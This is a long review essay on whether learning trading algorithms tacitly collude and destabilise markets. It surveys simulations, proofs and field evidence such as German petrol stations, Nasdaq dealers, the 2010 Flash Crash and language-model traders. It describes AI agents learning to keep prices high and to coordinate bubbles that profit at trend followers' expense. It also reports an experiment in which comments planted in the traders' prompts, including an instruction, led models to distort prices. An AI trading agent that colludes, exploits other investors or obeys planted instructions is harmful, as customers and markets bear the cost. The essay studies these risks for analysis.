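High profits alone do not show that learning traders are colluding. Two market makers might both keep quoting a 4-cent spread because undercutting would start a price war, or because neither has found out that undercutting pays. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious. Four criteria together would separate them:

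1. The traders earn more than they would under competition.
2. When one of them deviates to earn more, the others respond in a way that costs it money.
3. The traders then go back to cooperating.
4. No trader could earn more in the long run by changing its strategy, once it takes the others' responses into account.

Traders that have failed to learn can meet the first three by accident, so the fourth matters most, but it is also the hardest to check. Someone who has a copy of the rival's program and can stop it learning can calculate the best possible reply to it, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for pricing algorithms, but in a real market nobody outside the firm has the program.

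### Generators that punish, and generators that do not

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested similar criteria on four simulated power generators that bid to supply a small network. Each generator used deep reinforcement learning to set how steeply its bids rose with its output. It could observe its own profit and the price at every point on the network, but not the others' bids. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the generators in 18 versions of the market, for 100,000 rounds each, and studied three versions with high prices more closely.

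The researchers first made one generator bid for the highest immediate profit, given the others' latest bids. In two markets with low demand, at least two of the other three generators cut their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and later raised them again. In the third market, where demand was higher, the others barely responded and the deviator kept its gain.

Next they retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no weight on later profit. Bids did not fall consistently, as they had expected them to, but the punishment in the two low-demand markets disappeared. Finally, they let each generator in turn switch to the bid that would earn it the most immediate profit. In the low-demand markets the first to switch gained, but profits then mostly fell below their original level. The third market did not follow this pattern.

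Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the two low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion and that the third is not. Its high prices probably came from full power lines. When a line is full, customers beyond it have to buy from local generators, which can then charge more without cooperating.

The forced deviation is the best of these tests. The result of the second test was almost inevitable, because a generator with almost no memory can hardly punish anyone, and the high bids that remained suggest that punishment explains only part of the markup. The third test can distinguish collusion from the effect of full power lines, but not from a failure to learn. For example, the market makers who could choose only 4 cents or 3 cents might be stuck at 4 cents through bad luck. The first to undercut would still earn $3.00 instead of $2.00, and both would then earn $1.50, so they would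 pass the test without colluding. The generators' training also used information about the whole market that real competitors would not share.

The same criteria can be applied to the earlier experiments, all of which produced profits or costs better than competition would allow.

| Experiment | Do the others punish a deviation? | Could one trader gain by changing its strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing algorithms (Calvano and colleagues) | Yes, but price rises set off the same response | Yes, by 10–17% on average |
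| Speculators, little noise (Dou and colleagues) | Yes | Not by a small change; larger ones untested |
| Speculators, much noise (Dou and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Sellers with memory (Koulouris and Campajola) | Yes, very weakly | Not by the one deviation tested |
| Generators, low demand (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou) | Yes | Only one kind of change tested |
| Generators, higher demand (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou) | No | Yes |

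Nobody has yet shown that any of these cases meets all four criteria.

Some researchers use the term "pseudo-collusion" when traders choose strategies that are not individually best and reach a cooperative result without any way to punish one another. Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, looked for it among 100 simulated traders. Each chose how much of its wealth to invest in an asset and whether to pay for information about the asset's next payoff. If all the traders invested less, they could buy the fixed supply at a lower price. The price ended up slightly below the competitive level, even with so many traders.

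Pastushkov then took the traders that had settled on one strategy and calculated what each alternative would have earned. When information was free, 76% had settled on a strategy that was the best available at least half the time. When it was cheap but not free, only 30–36% had, and Pastushkov treats the others as pseudo-collusive. This goes too far, because a strategy can be bad for the trader without helping anyone else, as when a trader wastes money on information it doesn't need.

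### The case against calling it collusion

The simplest rival explanation is poor exploration. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) found that battery-operating algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and argued that imperfect exploration could be the cause. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) show that two Q-learners without memory can get stuck on cooperation if exploration fades too quickly. In their simulations, learners cooperated less when they explored more.

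More sophisticated algorithms often did not cooperate at all, and one kind consistently outperformed Q-learning. A firm that wants profit would therefore have good reason to avoid Q-learning. Abada and colleagues conclude from this that a firm's choice of an overly simple algorithm might itself be a sign of tacit collusion.

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, attributes the high prices to simultaneous experimentation. Each seller forms its first estimates while its rivals are choosing prices at random. These estimates can be badly wrong once the rivals stop experimenting, and the estimates are slow to change. Lambin reports that prices stay high even in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market without memory, where punishment is impossible. If so, the high prices and the apparent punishments both result from how the algorithms learn, and the punishments do not cause the high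 prices.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) also argue, in *Artificial Collusion*, that no sensible firm would train its algorithm this way. At the original experiment's discount factor of 0.95, £1 earned 500 periods from now is worth less than a billionth of £1 today. Collusion that takes hundreds of thousands of periods to learn therefore adds almost nothing to what the firm is trying to maximise. The 2026 journal version adds that competitors must commit to the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative the researchers tried performs better. They think firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate this closely. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, know of no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

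A further objection is that firms train their systems before using them, and the systems then meet unfamiliar rivals. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learners that captured 70–87% of the possible gain from collusion. They then matched learners from different pairs, with learning switched off. On average the new pairs played competitively, and more rounds did not change this. When the new rival also had different costs, the gain from collusion fell by 72% on average. Further learning restored much of it, but too slowly to be practical in a real market.

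Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a more direct sign that the algorithms had not learned to cooperate in general. They matched each trained seller with a simple program that charged a high price until the seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut the program, and they never returned to cooperation. Limited memory doesn't explain this, because a hand-written strategy with the same memory punished a rival and then resumed cooperating.

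### Replies, and why the cause may not matter

Calvano and colleagues (2023) tested whether learning sellers charge high prices because they explore too little, using a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Q-learners without memory that explored at random almost always ended up at the lowest profitable price. Learners with memory also competed when they cared little about later profit, but earned more than 80% of monopoly profit when they cared enough. If too little exploration were the cause, sellers should charge high prices however impatient they are. They did so when they started with profit estimates that were far too high and did not explore at random.

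This is good evidence that concern for the future can matter, though it conflicts with Lambin's result for sellers without memory. The difference may come from how customers behave. In Lambin's market, customers move only gradually to the cheaper seller, so a seller gains less from undercutting and can more easily miss the benefit.

The objection about slow learning is weaker in financial markets, where hundreds of thousands of periods can pass within days, too short a time for discounting to matter. But a firm would still lose money while its system explored. If it trained the system in a simulator to avoid those losses, Eschenbaum and colleagues' objection would apply. More sophisticated learning does not guarantee competition, since Frick's pricing algorithms, Cont and Xiong's dealers and Koulouris and Campajola's sellers all used more modern methods than Q-tables.

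Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that high prices can survive a change of rival when each algorithm remembers only its own last price. In some versions of the market, mostly those with high costs, prices stayed as high with a new rival as they had been in training. But an algorithm that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so the high prices that carry over best are not tacit collusion in the strict sense. This fits the expectation that a shared learning bias would survive in a new market more easily than a price trigger.

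Customers pay the same 4-cent spread whether market makers maintain it by threatening to punish undercutting or by mistake. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reject the punishment explanation but still regard the high prices and the harm as robust. The cause does affect how long the harm lasts. If the market makers are making a mistake, a rival with a better algorithm can profit by undercutting them, and the spread should narrow, whereas if they punish undercutting, the rival may learn to keep its own spread wide.

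High prices may not require threats or mistakes. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, argue that a firm commits itself to a strategy when it deploys an algorithm. If a rival knows how the algorithm will react, its most profitable response may be to charge a high price.

### A proof that some learners cannot collude

The strongest theoretical result on the sceptics' side is a June 2026 proof by Nisan and Zerah about domination-avoiding learners. Let $r_s(a)$ be what action $a$ earned, or would have earned, in period $s$. An action $a$ is $\delta$-dominated after $t$ periods if there is another action $a'$ such that

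$$\#\{\,s \le t : r_s(a) \ge r_s(a')\,\} \le \delta t$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, this means $a'$ has done better in at least 99% of periods. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any share $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ for which it ends up choosing $\delta$-dominated actions in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of periods.

Calvano and colleagues' original market shows how the proof works. Prices there run up to 1.97, and the competitive price is about 1.47. Ignoring the gaps between permitted prices, the argument goes like this:

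1. The best reply to a rival at 1.97 is about 1.68. Any higher price earns less than 1.68 does, whatever the rival charges, so both sellers almost stop using prices above 1.68.
2. The best reply to 1.68 is about 1.56. Since rivals now hardly ever charge more than 1.68, prices above 1.56 do worse than 1.56 in nearly every period, and the sellers drop those too.
3. The next two rounds lower the limit to about 1.51 and 1.49, and so on towards 1.47. Prices that are too low disappear in the same way.

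With the 15 permitted prices, the theorem guarantees that both sellers end up within about 0.08 of the competitive price nearly all the time. Q-learners in this market typically charged about 1.78.

The no-internal-regret learning that Onger and Foscari gave their market makers is domination-avoiding. A learner that remembers the last prices also qualifies if it treats each remembered situation as a separate problem and considers only immediate profit, so memory alone is not enough for collusion. The theorem does not cover Q-learning, because Q-learning plans ahead. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents will plan ahead too.

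The proof also applies only when both sellers are domination-avoiding, while Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found high prices in cases where only one seller used a standard no-regret method. It describes the long run and does not show how soon prices fall.

Noise is probably a bigger problem in financial markets. In the earlier example, two market makers sell a share at £10.01 when it is equally likely to be worth £9.90 or £10.10. If one undercuts the other by 0.1p, it wins the whole order and earns 0.4p more on average. But when the share turns out to be worth £10.10, it loses 9.1p instead of the 4.5p it would have lost if they had split the order. Because undercutting does worse in half of all sales, the £10.01 quote is not dominated, and a market maker that avoids dominated quotes could keep it forever. The stricter no-internal-regret rule would still prevent this, because it depends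 on average profit.

### Petrol stations and Nasdaq dealers

The closest field evidence on learning algorithms comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent changes and faster responses to rivals. In the 2020 version of their study, margins rose by about 9% at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with just two stations, margins did not change if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the algorithms taking time to learn.

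The comparison with stations that had no competitors is useful because software that only predicted demand better should have helped those stations too. But Assad and colleagues could not see the programs, so they could not rule out a fixed rule. Two stations that both ran a rule to match each other's prices might also compete less. Calvano and colleagues note that studies of this kind, including one of sellers on Amazon, typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the high prices.

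The best-known case in a financial market involved people. In the early 1990s, dealers on the American share market Nasdaq quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz found that for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $10⅛. Avoiding odd eighths kept the spread at 25 cents or more. After newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest shares suddenly began to use odd eighths, and their spreads fell by nearly half. Dealers' costs cannot have halved overnight, so the earlier spreads were probably well above the competitive level.

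The Nasdaq affair shows that many competing dealers can keep spreads wide for years. The coordination was not entirely tacit, however, since the US Justice Department later alleged that dealers had pressured colleagues who broke the convention, including by telephone. Pastushkov cites the affair as evidence that prices above the competitive level are quite common in financial markets, but one episode is limited support for such a general claim.

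The evidence on learning traders still comes from simulated markets. Lillo and Macrì say that research on collusion in financial markets has only just begun. If learning traders have cooperated in a real market, outsiders would have struggled to notice.

Nobody knows what the competitive spread would be, because it depends on how many customers are informed. An outsider who sees a 6p spread therefore cannot tell whether the market makers are earning nothing or making a large profit. The data that might settle this, such as each firm's orders, profits and learning rules, are mostly private.

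Even complete trading records might not be enough to establish cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that market data show only what one group of algorithms did together, not what each would have done if another had behaved differently. If a threat of punishment works perfectly, nobody undercuts and the punishment never appears in the data. The Nasdaq dealers left an obvious gap in their quotes by avoiding odd eighths, but learning market makers could keep a wide spread without avoiding any particular price.

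Few firms let learning systems trade on their own, so there have been few opportunities for a case to arise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such systems would cooperate in real markets. If there was only a 10% chance that such cooperation would have come to light by now, the lack of a known case should lower that estimate to 47%. If the chance was 80%, the estimate should fall to 17%. The 10% figure is probably closer to the truth, because the data are private, the benchmarks are unknown and so few systems trade autonomously.

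## When do learning traders make prices unstable?

Cooperation can leave prices wrong but steady, but learning traders might also make prices swing more than the news justifies. Researchers have modelled three ways this could happen. A learner may buy more because buying has just been profitable, a few learners may create a bubble at the expense of trend followers, or many similar systems may sell at the same time. Simultaneous selling can happen even if the systems don't learn.

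### Buying what has just paid

Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, studied a market in which one large Q-learner trades with rational investors. The learner's behaviour depends on a single number, $Q$, which is its estimate of the value of buying minus its estimate of the value of selling. If a share returns $R$ pounds, a buyer gains $R$ and a seller loses $R$. The learner updates both estimates whichever trade it made, so

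$$Q \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q + 2\alpha R$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. It then holds

$$N = \frac{1-e^{-Q/\beta}}{1+e^{-Q/\beta}}$$

shares, a number between −1 and 1. A smaller $\beta$ makes it commit more strongly to whichever side looks better. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 1. When $Q$ is 0, the learner holds nothing, and a return of £1 raises $Q$ to 0.2, so it buys a tenth of a share. When $Q$ is 5, it already holds almost a full share, and the same return hardly affects its position.

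The learner's purchase raises the price, which adds to the return and raises $Q$ again. Banerjee and Szydlowski show that the volatility of the price is

$$\sigma_P = \frac{\sigma}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{1-2\alpha\,\Pi'(Q)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the volatility of dividends and $r$ is the interest rate, so $\sigma/r$ is what price volatility would be without the learner. $\Pi'(Q)$ is how much the price rises when $Q$ rises by one. The second factor has the same form as the 1/(1 − g) for a crowd of trend followers. If a one-unit rise in $Q$ adds £1 to the price, a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies volatility by 1.25, and a rate of 0.3 multiplies it by 2.5. At 0.5, no finite price would balance supply and demand.

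Banerjee and Szydlowski prove that their market has an equilibrium below that limit, so prices are volatile but never explode. A high $Q$ pushes up the price, which makes later purchases less profitable and brings $Q$ back down. Price moves therefore tend to partly reverse. Volatility is highest when $Q$ is near zero, because a small gain or loss then changes the learner's position most. It also rises with the learning rate and with the learner's share of the market.

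Updating both estimates ended spontaneous coupling and the speculators' learning bias, so a correction that stops traders from cooperating does not necessarily make prices stable.

Treating many learners as one large learner also has some basis, because separate learners can become more alike. If two learners follow this rule with the same learning rate and see the same returns, the gap between their values of $Q$ shrinks by a share $\alpha$ each period, whatever those values were at the start. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, more than half of the gap disappears within seven periods. Firms could therefore end up trading in the same way without copying one another's systems, although different learning rates would keep their trading different.

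In the model, rational investors can work out the learner's settings from prices almost immediately and so predict its orders. Real investors would take longer, and might do less to stabilise the price.

### Building a bubble together

Traders who buy after a price rise are predictable, so other traders can profit from them. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with three groups: investors who follow trends, arbitrageurs who have limited ability to correct wrong prices, and a few informed speculators.

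A simple example shows what the speculators could gain. Suppose a share is worth £10 and each share traded moves the price by 1p.

1. Two speculators buy 50 shares each. The price rises to £11, and they pay £10.50 on average.
2. Trend followers respond to the £1 rise by buying 100 shares, which takes the price to £12.
3. The speculators sell their 100 shares as the price falls back to £11. They receive £11.50 on average, so each gains £50.
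4. The trend followers, who paid £11.50 on average, sell as the price returns to £10. They lose £100 in total.

A speculator acting alone would gain only £25, because its smaller purchase would attract fewer followers. But Dou identifies two obstacles to speculators acting together.

Once the bubble is large, each speculator has a reason to abandon the plan and sell slightly before the other. At £12, the first to sell receives £11.75 a share on average and gains £62.50, while the other gains only £37.50. If both sell before the trend followers arrive, neither gains anything. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because a plan that suits everyone at the start no longer suits them later.

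Punishment is also weak when no large bubble has formed. In the example, a speculator that refuses to buy at the start holds no overpriced shares, so the other speculator cannot hurt it by selling.

The learners in the experiment overcame both obstacles without communicating. They used a form of Q-learning with a planning module, which helps the algorithm predict how a trade today will change the situation it faces later. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, contrasts this with the "reactive" Q-learning of the earlier speculators, which did not produce such bubbles. Dou reports that the planning learners discovered "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein compares these rules to the price triggers in the earlier experiment, but adds that the more complex scheme takes more to sustain. Presumably the learners respond to an unexpected price both while the bubble grows and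 while they unwind it, so a learner that cheats loses later profits too.

In the price path that Goldstein shows, the bubble starts when good news raises the asset's value. The learners buy together and push the price above the new value, then sell until it returns to that value. They can also push a price too low and then buy until it recovers. According to Dou, the learners settle on these strategies when trend following is strong.

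That makes this the closest experimental counterpart to Hall's imagined Flo, which learns that turmoil is profitable. One price path shows that learners can do this, but not how often they do it or how much they gain. Noise could also prevent it, because the earlier speculators' price trigger worked only with very little noise, and a scheme with several triggers seems unlikely to tolerate more.

### When market makers leave

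Profit-seeking traders can strengthen a trend without intending to create a bubble. A further part of Aldridge's model of a cryptocurrency exchange lets other traders join the followers' latest move for one period, bet against it or stay out. Each completed trade costs a fee.

Betting against the move loses money on average, because the followers' next orders push the price further that way. Joining the move becomes more profitable as more traders join, because their orders make it more likely to continue. Relative to the size of typical news, a lone joiner earns 0.185 before fees, while each trader earns 0.216 if everyone joins. A fee of 0.20 falls between these two profits, so learners should end up either all joining or all staying out. In simulations, fewer than 1% were joining at the end when 15% joined at the start, compared with 98% when 40% joined at the start. The average run of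 falls lasted about 3.6 periods if everyone joined and 2.6 if nobody did.

Aldridge then adds market makers, who take the other side of the followers' orders and hold the position for one period. They lose money on a position if the trend continues. With a fee low enough that joining always pays, the market behaves as follows:

| Capital of traders joining trends, relative to followers' capital | Market makers |
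|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | Stay, and return if they have left |
| Between 0.7 and 1.7 | Stay if already present, but do not return if they have left |
| Above 1.7 | All leave |

In the paper's units, the market makers leave when the joiners' capital reaches 0.51 and return only when it falls below 0.21. The gap exists because market makers shorten trends, which keeps their business profitable. Once they leave, trends last longer, so any market maker that returned alone would lose money. The width of the gap, 0.30, equals the amount of the followers' trading that the market makers can absorb. When Aldridge let the traders adjust gradually, the gap was wider because adjustment slows near each threshold. Liquidity collapsed at about 0.6 and recovered at about 0.1.

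If a regulator waited for a collapse and then restored the previous level of trend-chasing, liquidity would not return. But the immediate damage in this example is modest, since the average run of falls lengthens only from 3.0 to 3.4 periods when the market makers leave. The model also has no outside price that could pull the exchange's price back. If traders could buy the same asset more cheaply elsewhere, they might profit by betting against a rise.

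Real cryptocurrency prices show little sign of such feedback on average. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) examined about 17,200 hourly returns for each of three coins between March 2024 and February 2026. If trend followers dominated, price moves would tend to continue, and prices would vary more over two hours than two unrelated hourly moves would imply. The excess variance was 1.0% to 1.7%, small enough to be chance. Under the simple conditions of the paper's model, a sample that long would usually reveal feedback even if it were only about 4% as large as typical news.

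However, an average over two years can hide a short episode. All three coins had their worst hour at the same time, on 10 October 2025, when they fell by 14% to 28%. Hourly data also cannot reveal feedback that starts and ends within minutes. The data do not identify which trades came from learning systems, so even clear evidence of feedback would not show that learning caused it.

### Selling at the same time

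Similar systems can destabilise a market simply by reacting to the same event. When American share prices crashed in October 1987, investors were managing $60–90 billion of shares using formulas that required selling as prices fell. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) asks whether AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings could recreate that situation.

Kohli's simulated agents form a view of the market, choose a portfolio, check its risk and trade. They follow fixed rules and do not learn, but Kohli sets how similar their views are to match measurements of real AI models. Half of them sell shares when volatility rises above a target. Three in ten halve a client's exposure to shares after a loss of more than 15%. The agents trade 20 large American shares, whose returns Kohli draws from real data for 1990–2022.

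In a simplified version where price impact is proportional to the amount sold, an initial fall $\Delta p_0$ grows to

$$\frac{\Delta p_0}{1-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\pi\,\varepsilon\,\lambda\,w}{D}$$

Here $w$ is the share of the market that the agents manage, $\pi$ is the fraction of their money under such a risk rule, $\varepsilon$ is how much they sell under the rule per unit fall in price, and $\lambda/D$ is the price impact. The multiplier is the same as for trend followers, except that money under a common rule replaces the number of traders, so the fall has no limit once $\kappa$ reaches 1.

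In the full model, the agents never came near that limit. Kohli used a more realistic rule for price impact, in which selling four times as much moves the price only about twice as far, so each round of selling lowers the price less than it would under proportional impact. Even when impact was proportional, every agent followed a risk rule and AI managed a fifth of the market, the estimated $\kappa$ reached only 0.06. The agents' sales did damage mainly because so many happened together, not because each fall triggered a much larger one.

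The more money the agents managed, the more their trading deepened the worst falls. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, their trading lowered the market by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These effects were 1.5 to 1.9 times those of automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, with different clients reviewed on different days. Ordinary volatility barely changed, rising from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

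Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing a tenth of the market:

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change in the fall with agents, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.5 deeper |
| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.5 shallower |
| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.8 deeper |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.6 deeper |
| 2022 | 17.8% | About the same |

The agents did the most harm in the sudden crash of 2020. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point, which made the final fall slightly shallower.

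Spreading Kohli's agents across ten equal suppliers of AI models did not reduce market-wide selling, although regulators often worry that too many firms rely on the same few models. The agents' shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. Varying the settings of their risk rules cut the worst falls by about half. The number of suppliers did matter when one supplier's model produced an error. An error in a model used by 80% of agents lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when 10% of agents used it.

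These estimates depend heavily on how other investors would behave. Kohli's model leaves out bargain hunters, who would soften the falls by buying when the agents sell too cheaply. It also leaves out traders who sell first because they expect the agents to sell, which could make the falls worse. The simulation is best used to compare risks, not to forecast how much a real crash would deepen.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

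The best-documented case of instability between automated trading systems happened before most of this research. On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4% fell by another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. The two main American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They describe this sequence:

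1. At 2.32 pm, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts, then began selling them on. The extra trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
3. In 14 seconds from 2.45 and 13 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.
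4. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to recover.
5. Many automated traders in individual shares had meanwhile withdrawn. Over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

This could happen without a faulty rule in any of these systems. Selling a fixed share of recent volume is a sensible way to avoid moving a price, as long as high volume means many people want to buy. But that afternoon, much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

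CME, the futures exchange, disputed how much blame the fund deserved, pointing out that the fund's sales were only 1.3% of the day's volume in the contract. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This suggests that their usual trading could not absorb such heavy selling.

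In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. They said his orders had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to related charges the next year. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, studied the full record of orders and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. They found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

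The crash is good evidence that harmless-looking rules can combine badly and that liquidity can vanish in seconds. It is not evidence that learning makes either more likely, because the systems involved were not learning agents of the kind the experiments study. The fund's program followed a fixed instruction, and the official account does not require any system to have learned from the others.

### When learning steadies prices

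Learning can also push prices back towards where they should be. Banerjee and Szydlowski show this in a second version of their model, where the rational investors have risks to hedge. Suppose three-quarters of them want to sell the share to offset a risk elsewhere, such as in their income. Their selling keeps the price low, and the Q-learner learns that buying is profitable. Its purchases raise the price, which helps the sellers but hurts the investors who were already profiting by buying from them. Investors can be better off on average even though the price is more volatile, so volatility alone is a poor measure of harm.

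A trader that knows what an asset is worth has a reason to correct errors in its price, at least when it competes with other informed traders. In the bubble experiment, however, informed learners found it more profitable to exploit trend followers first, which they could do because arbitrageurs were unable to fully correct the price.

A trader's training experience may matter as much as its learning algorithm. Dwarakanath, Balch and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning traders in ABIDES, a simulated market, with or without asset-price bubbles. Traders trained without bubbles behaved like short-term trend followers and amplified bubbles when they occurred, while those trained with them behaved like value traders and tended to suppress bubbles.

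This result suggests a possible remedy, since a firm could add bubbles to its training data even though real ones are rare. But the benefit may not last if systems keep learning. Traders that suppress bubbles stop encountering the events that taught them to do so, and a system that updates its estimates through years of calm could gradually return to following trends. A firm would also need a reason to stay cautious while its rivals profited from a rising price.

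## Do traders built on language models behave differently?

Traders built on language models can trade alike without learning from one another. Most of the simulated traders described so far began with no knowledge of the market and learned from their own profits, so any coordination had to develop while they traded. A language-model trader starts with knowledge and habits from its training text, and it may run on the same model as thousands of others. This has made prices more accurate in some cases and less stable in others, depending on the model, its instructions and what it was reading.

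### What a language model brings to the market

A language model picks up facts about companies, valuation methods and past crashes as it learns to predict text during pretraining. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a model was given company earnings calls from 2019 and listed COVID-19 as a risk.

When a trader's weights stay fixed, a loss affects its later decisions only if a later prompt mentions it. A trader that never sees its own results resembles Hall's imagined Val more than Flo. It may sell at the same moment as every other copy of the model, but it cannot learn to cooperate with or exploit them. But if the prompt includes past prices and profits, the model can change its strategy within a few periods, while a Q-learner needs thousands of trials.

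Ren and colleagues point out that a vendor may update a model after a trading firm has tested it. If many firms use that model, their traders could all start behaving differently on the same day, for reasons that have nothing to do with the market.

### When every trader reads the same commentary

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first measured how alike different models are. They gave seven models 64 market situations and removed the part of each order that a simple response to mispricing would explain. If what remained were independent from one model to the next, it would cancel out across a large group. If it has an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the group's average is

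$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for one model and $N$ is the number of models. Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, $\sigma^2$ was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging eight models would therefore reduce the variance only to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if they were independent.

Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, but whether they came from the same company made no detectable difference. That fits Kohli's finding that spreading agents across ten suppliers did not reduce market-wide selling. But the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would. The models also all saw the same price trends and analysts' views, so the measured correlation would include sensible responses to that shared information.

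In a second experiment, copies of one model traded alongside noise traders for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and every language-model trader received a noisy estimate of it. The larger the language-model traders' share of the market, the more closely the price followed the true value. When they made up the whole market, the average pricing error was 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini was the less capable model, but it placed larger orders when the price was wrong.

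Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every trader's prompt in every round, all saying that the estimate was 25–30% too high and that the trader should use a lower one. When the true value rose to 120, a trader that believed this would have valued the asset at 92–96 and sold at a price of 100, although the asset was cheap. With no noise traders left, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

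This shows that a shared false signal can turn traders that correct prices into traders that distort them. The evidence that more capable models are riskier is weaker. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the wrong direction most often, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment did not test whether models from different companies would fail together. Because the comments included an instruction, some of the damage came from models obeying it rather than misjudging the asset.

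### Identical investors that disagree

Sharing a model does not guarantee sharing a decision. In a working paper for the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, compared language-model investors with Q-learners in a model of a mutual fund. Thirty of the fund's 50 investors must decide whether to take out £1 now or stay. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave, so staying pays

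$$\frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$$

where $W$ is the number of investors who leave and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. If $\theta$ is 0.55, an investor's options are:

| Other investors who leave | Payoff from leaving | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.00 | £1.10 |
| 13 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| 29 | £1.00 | £0.72 |

Whatever the others do, leaving is best when $\theta$ is below 0.5 and staying is best when it is above 0.77, and both kinds of investor learned or worked this out. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others will do.

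After 500,000 rounds of practice, the Q-learners all left when $\theta$ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language-model investors decided once, without practice. Each was a separate request to DeepSeek R1, with an identical prompt and the randomness setting at zero, yet some left and others stayed. Tiny numerical differences between requests led the model to reason differently. Some investors expected the rest to stay because that was best for everyone, while others prepared for the worst case or assumed that each of the other investors was equally likely to leave or stay.

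The Q-learners' coordination became harmful when Anand and colleagues added a risk of default. The fund's investments now paid double with probability $\theta$ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language-model investors calculated that average and behaved as before. The Q-learners kept leaving the fund until $\theta$ reached roughly 0.85.

The cause resembles the learning bias that made simulated speculators too timid. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying is worth £1.60 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts a Q-learner's estimate by a tenth, and five in a row take it below £1. The chance of five defaults in five rounds is only about 1 in 3,000, but the investors play far more rounds than that. After five straight defaults they seldom stay again, so the estimate remains too low. This bias makes the Q-learners poorer, whereas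 the speculators gained from theirs at other investors' expense.

Once each language-model investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of $\theta$, they all reasoned that any investor whose estimate fell below a cutoff would leave. When $\theta$ was 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed.

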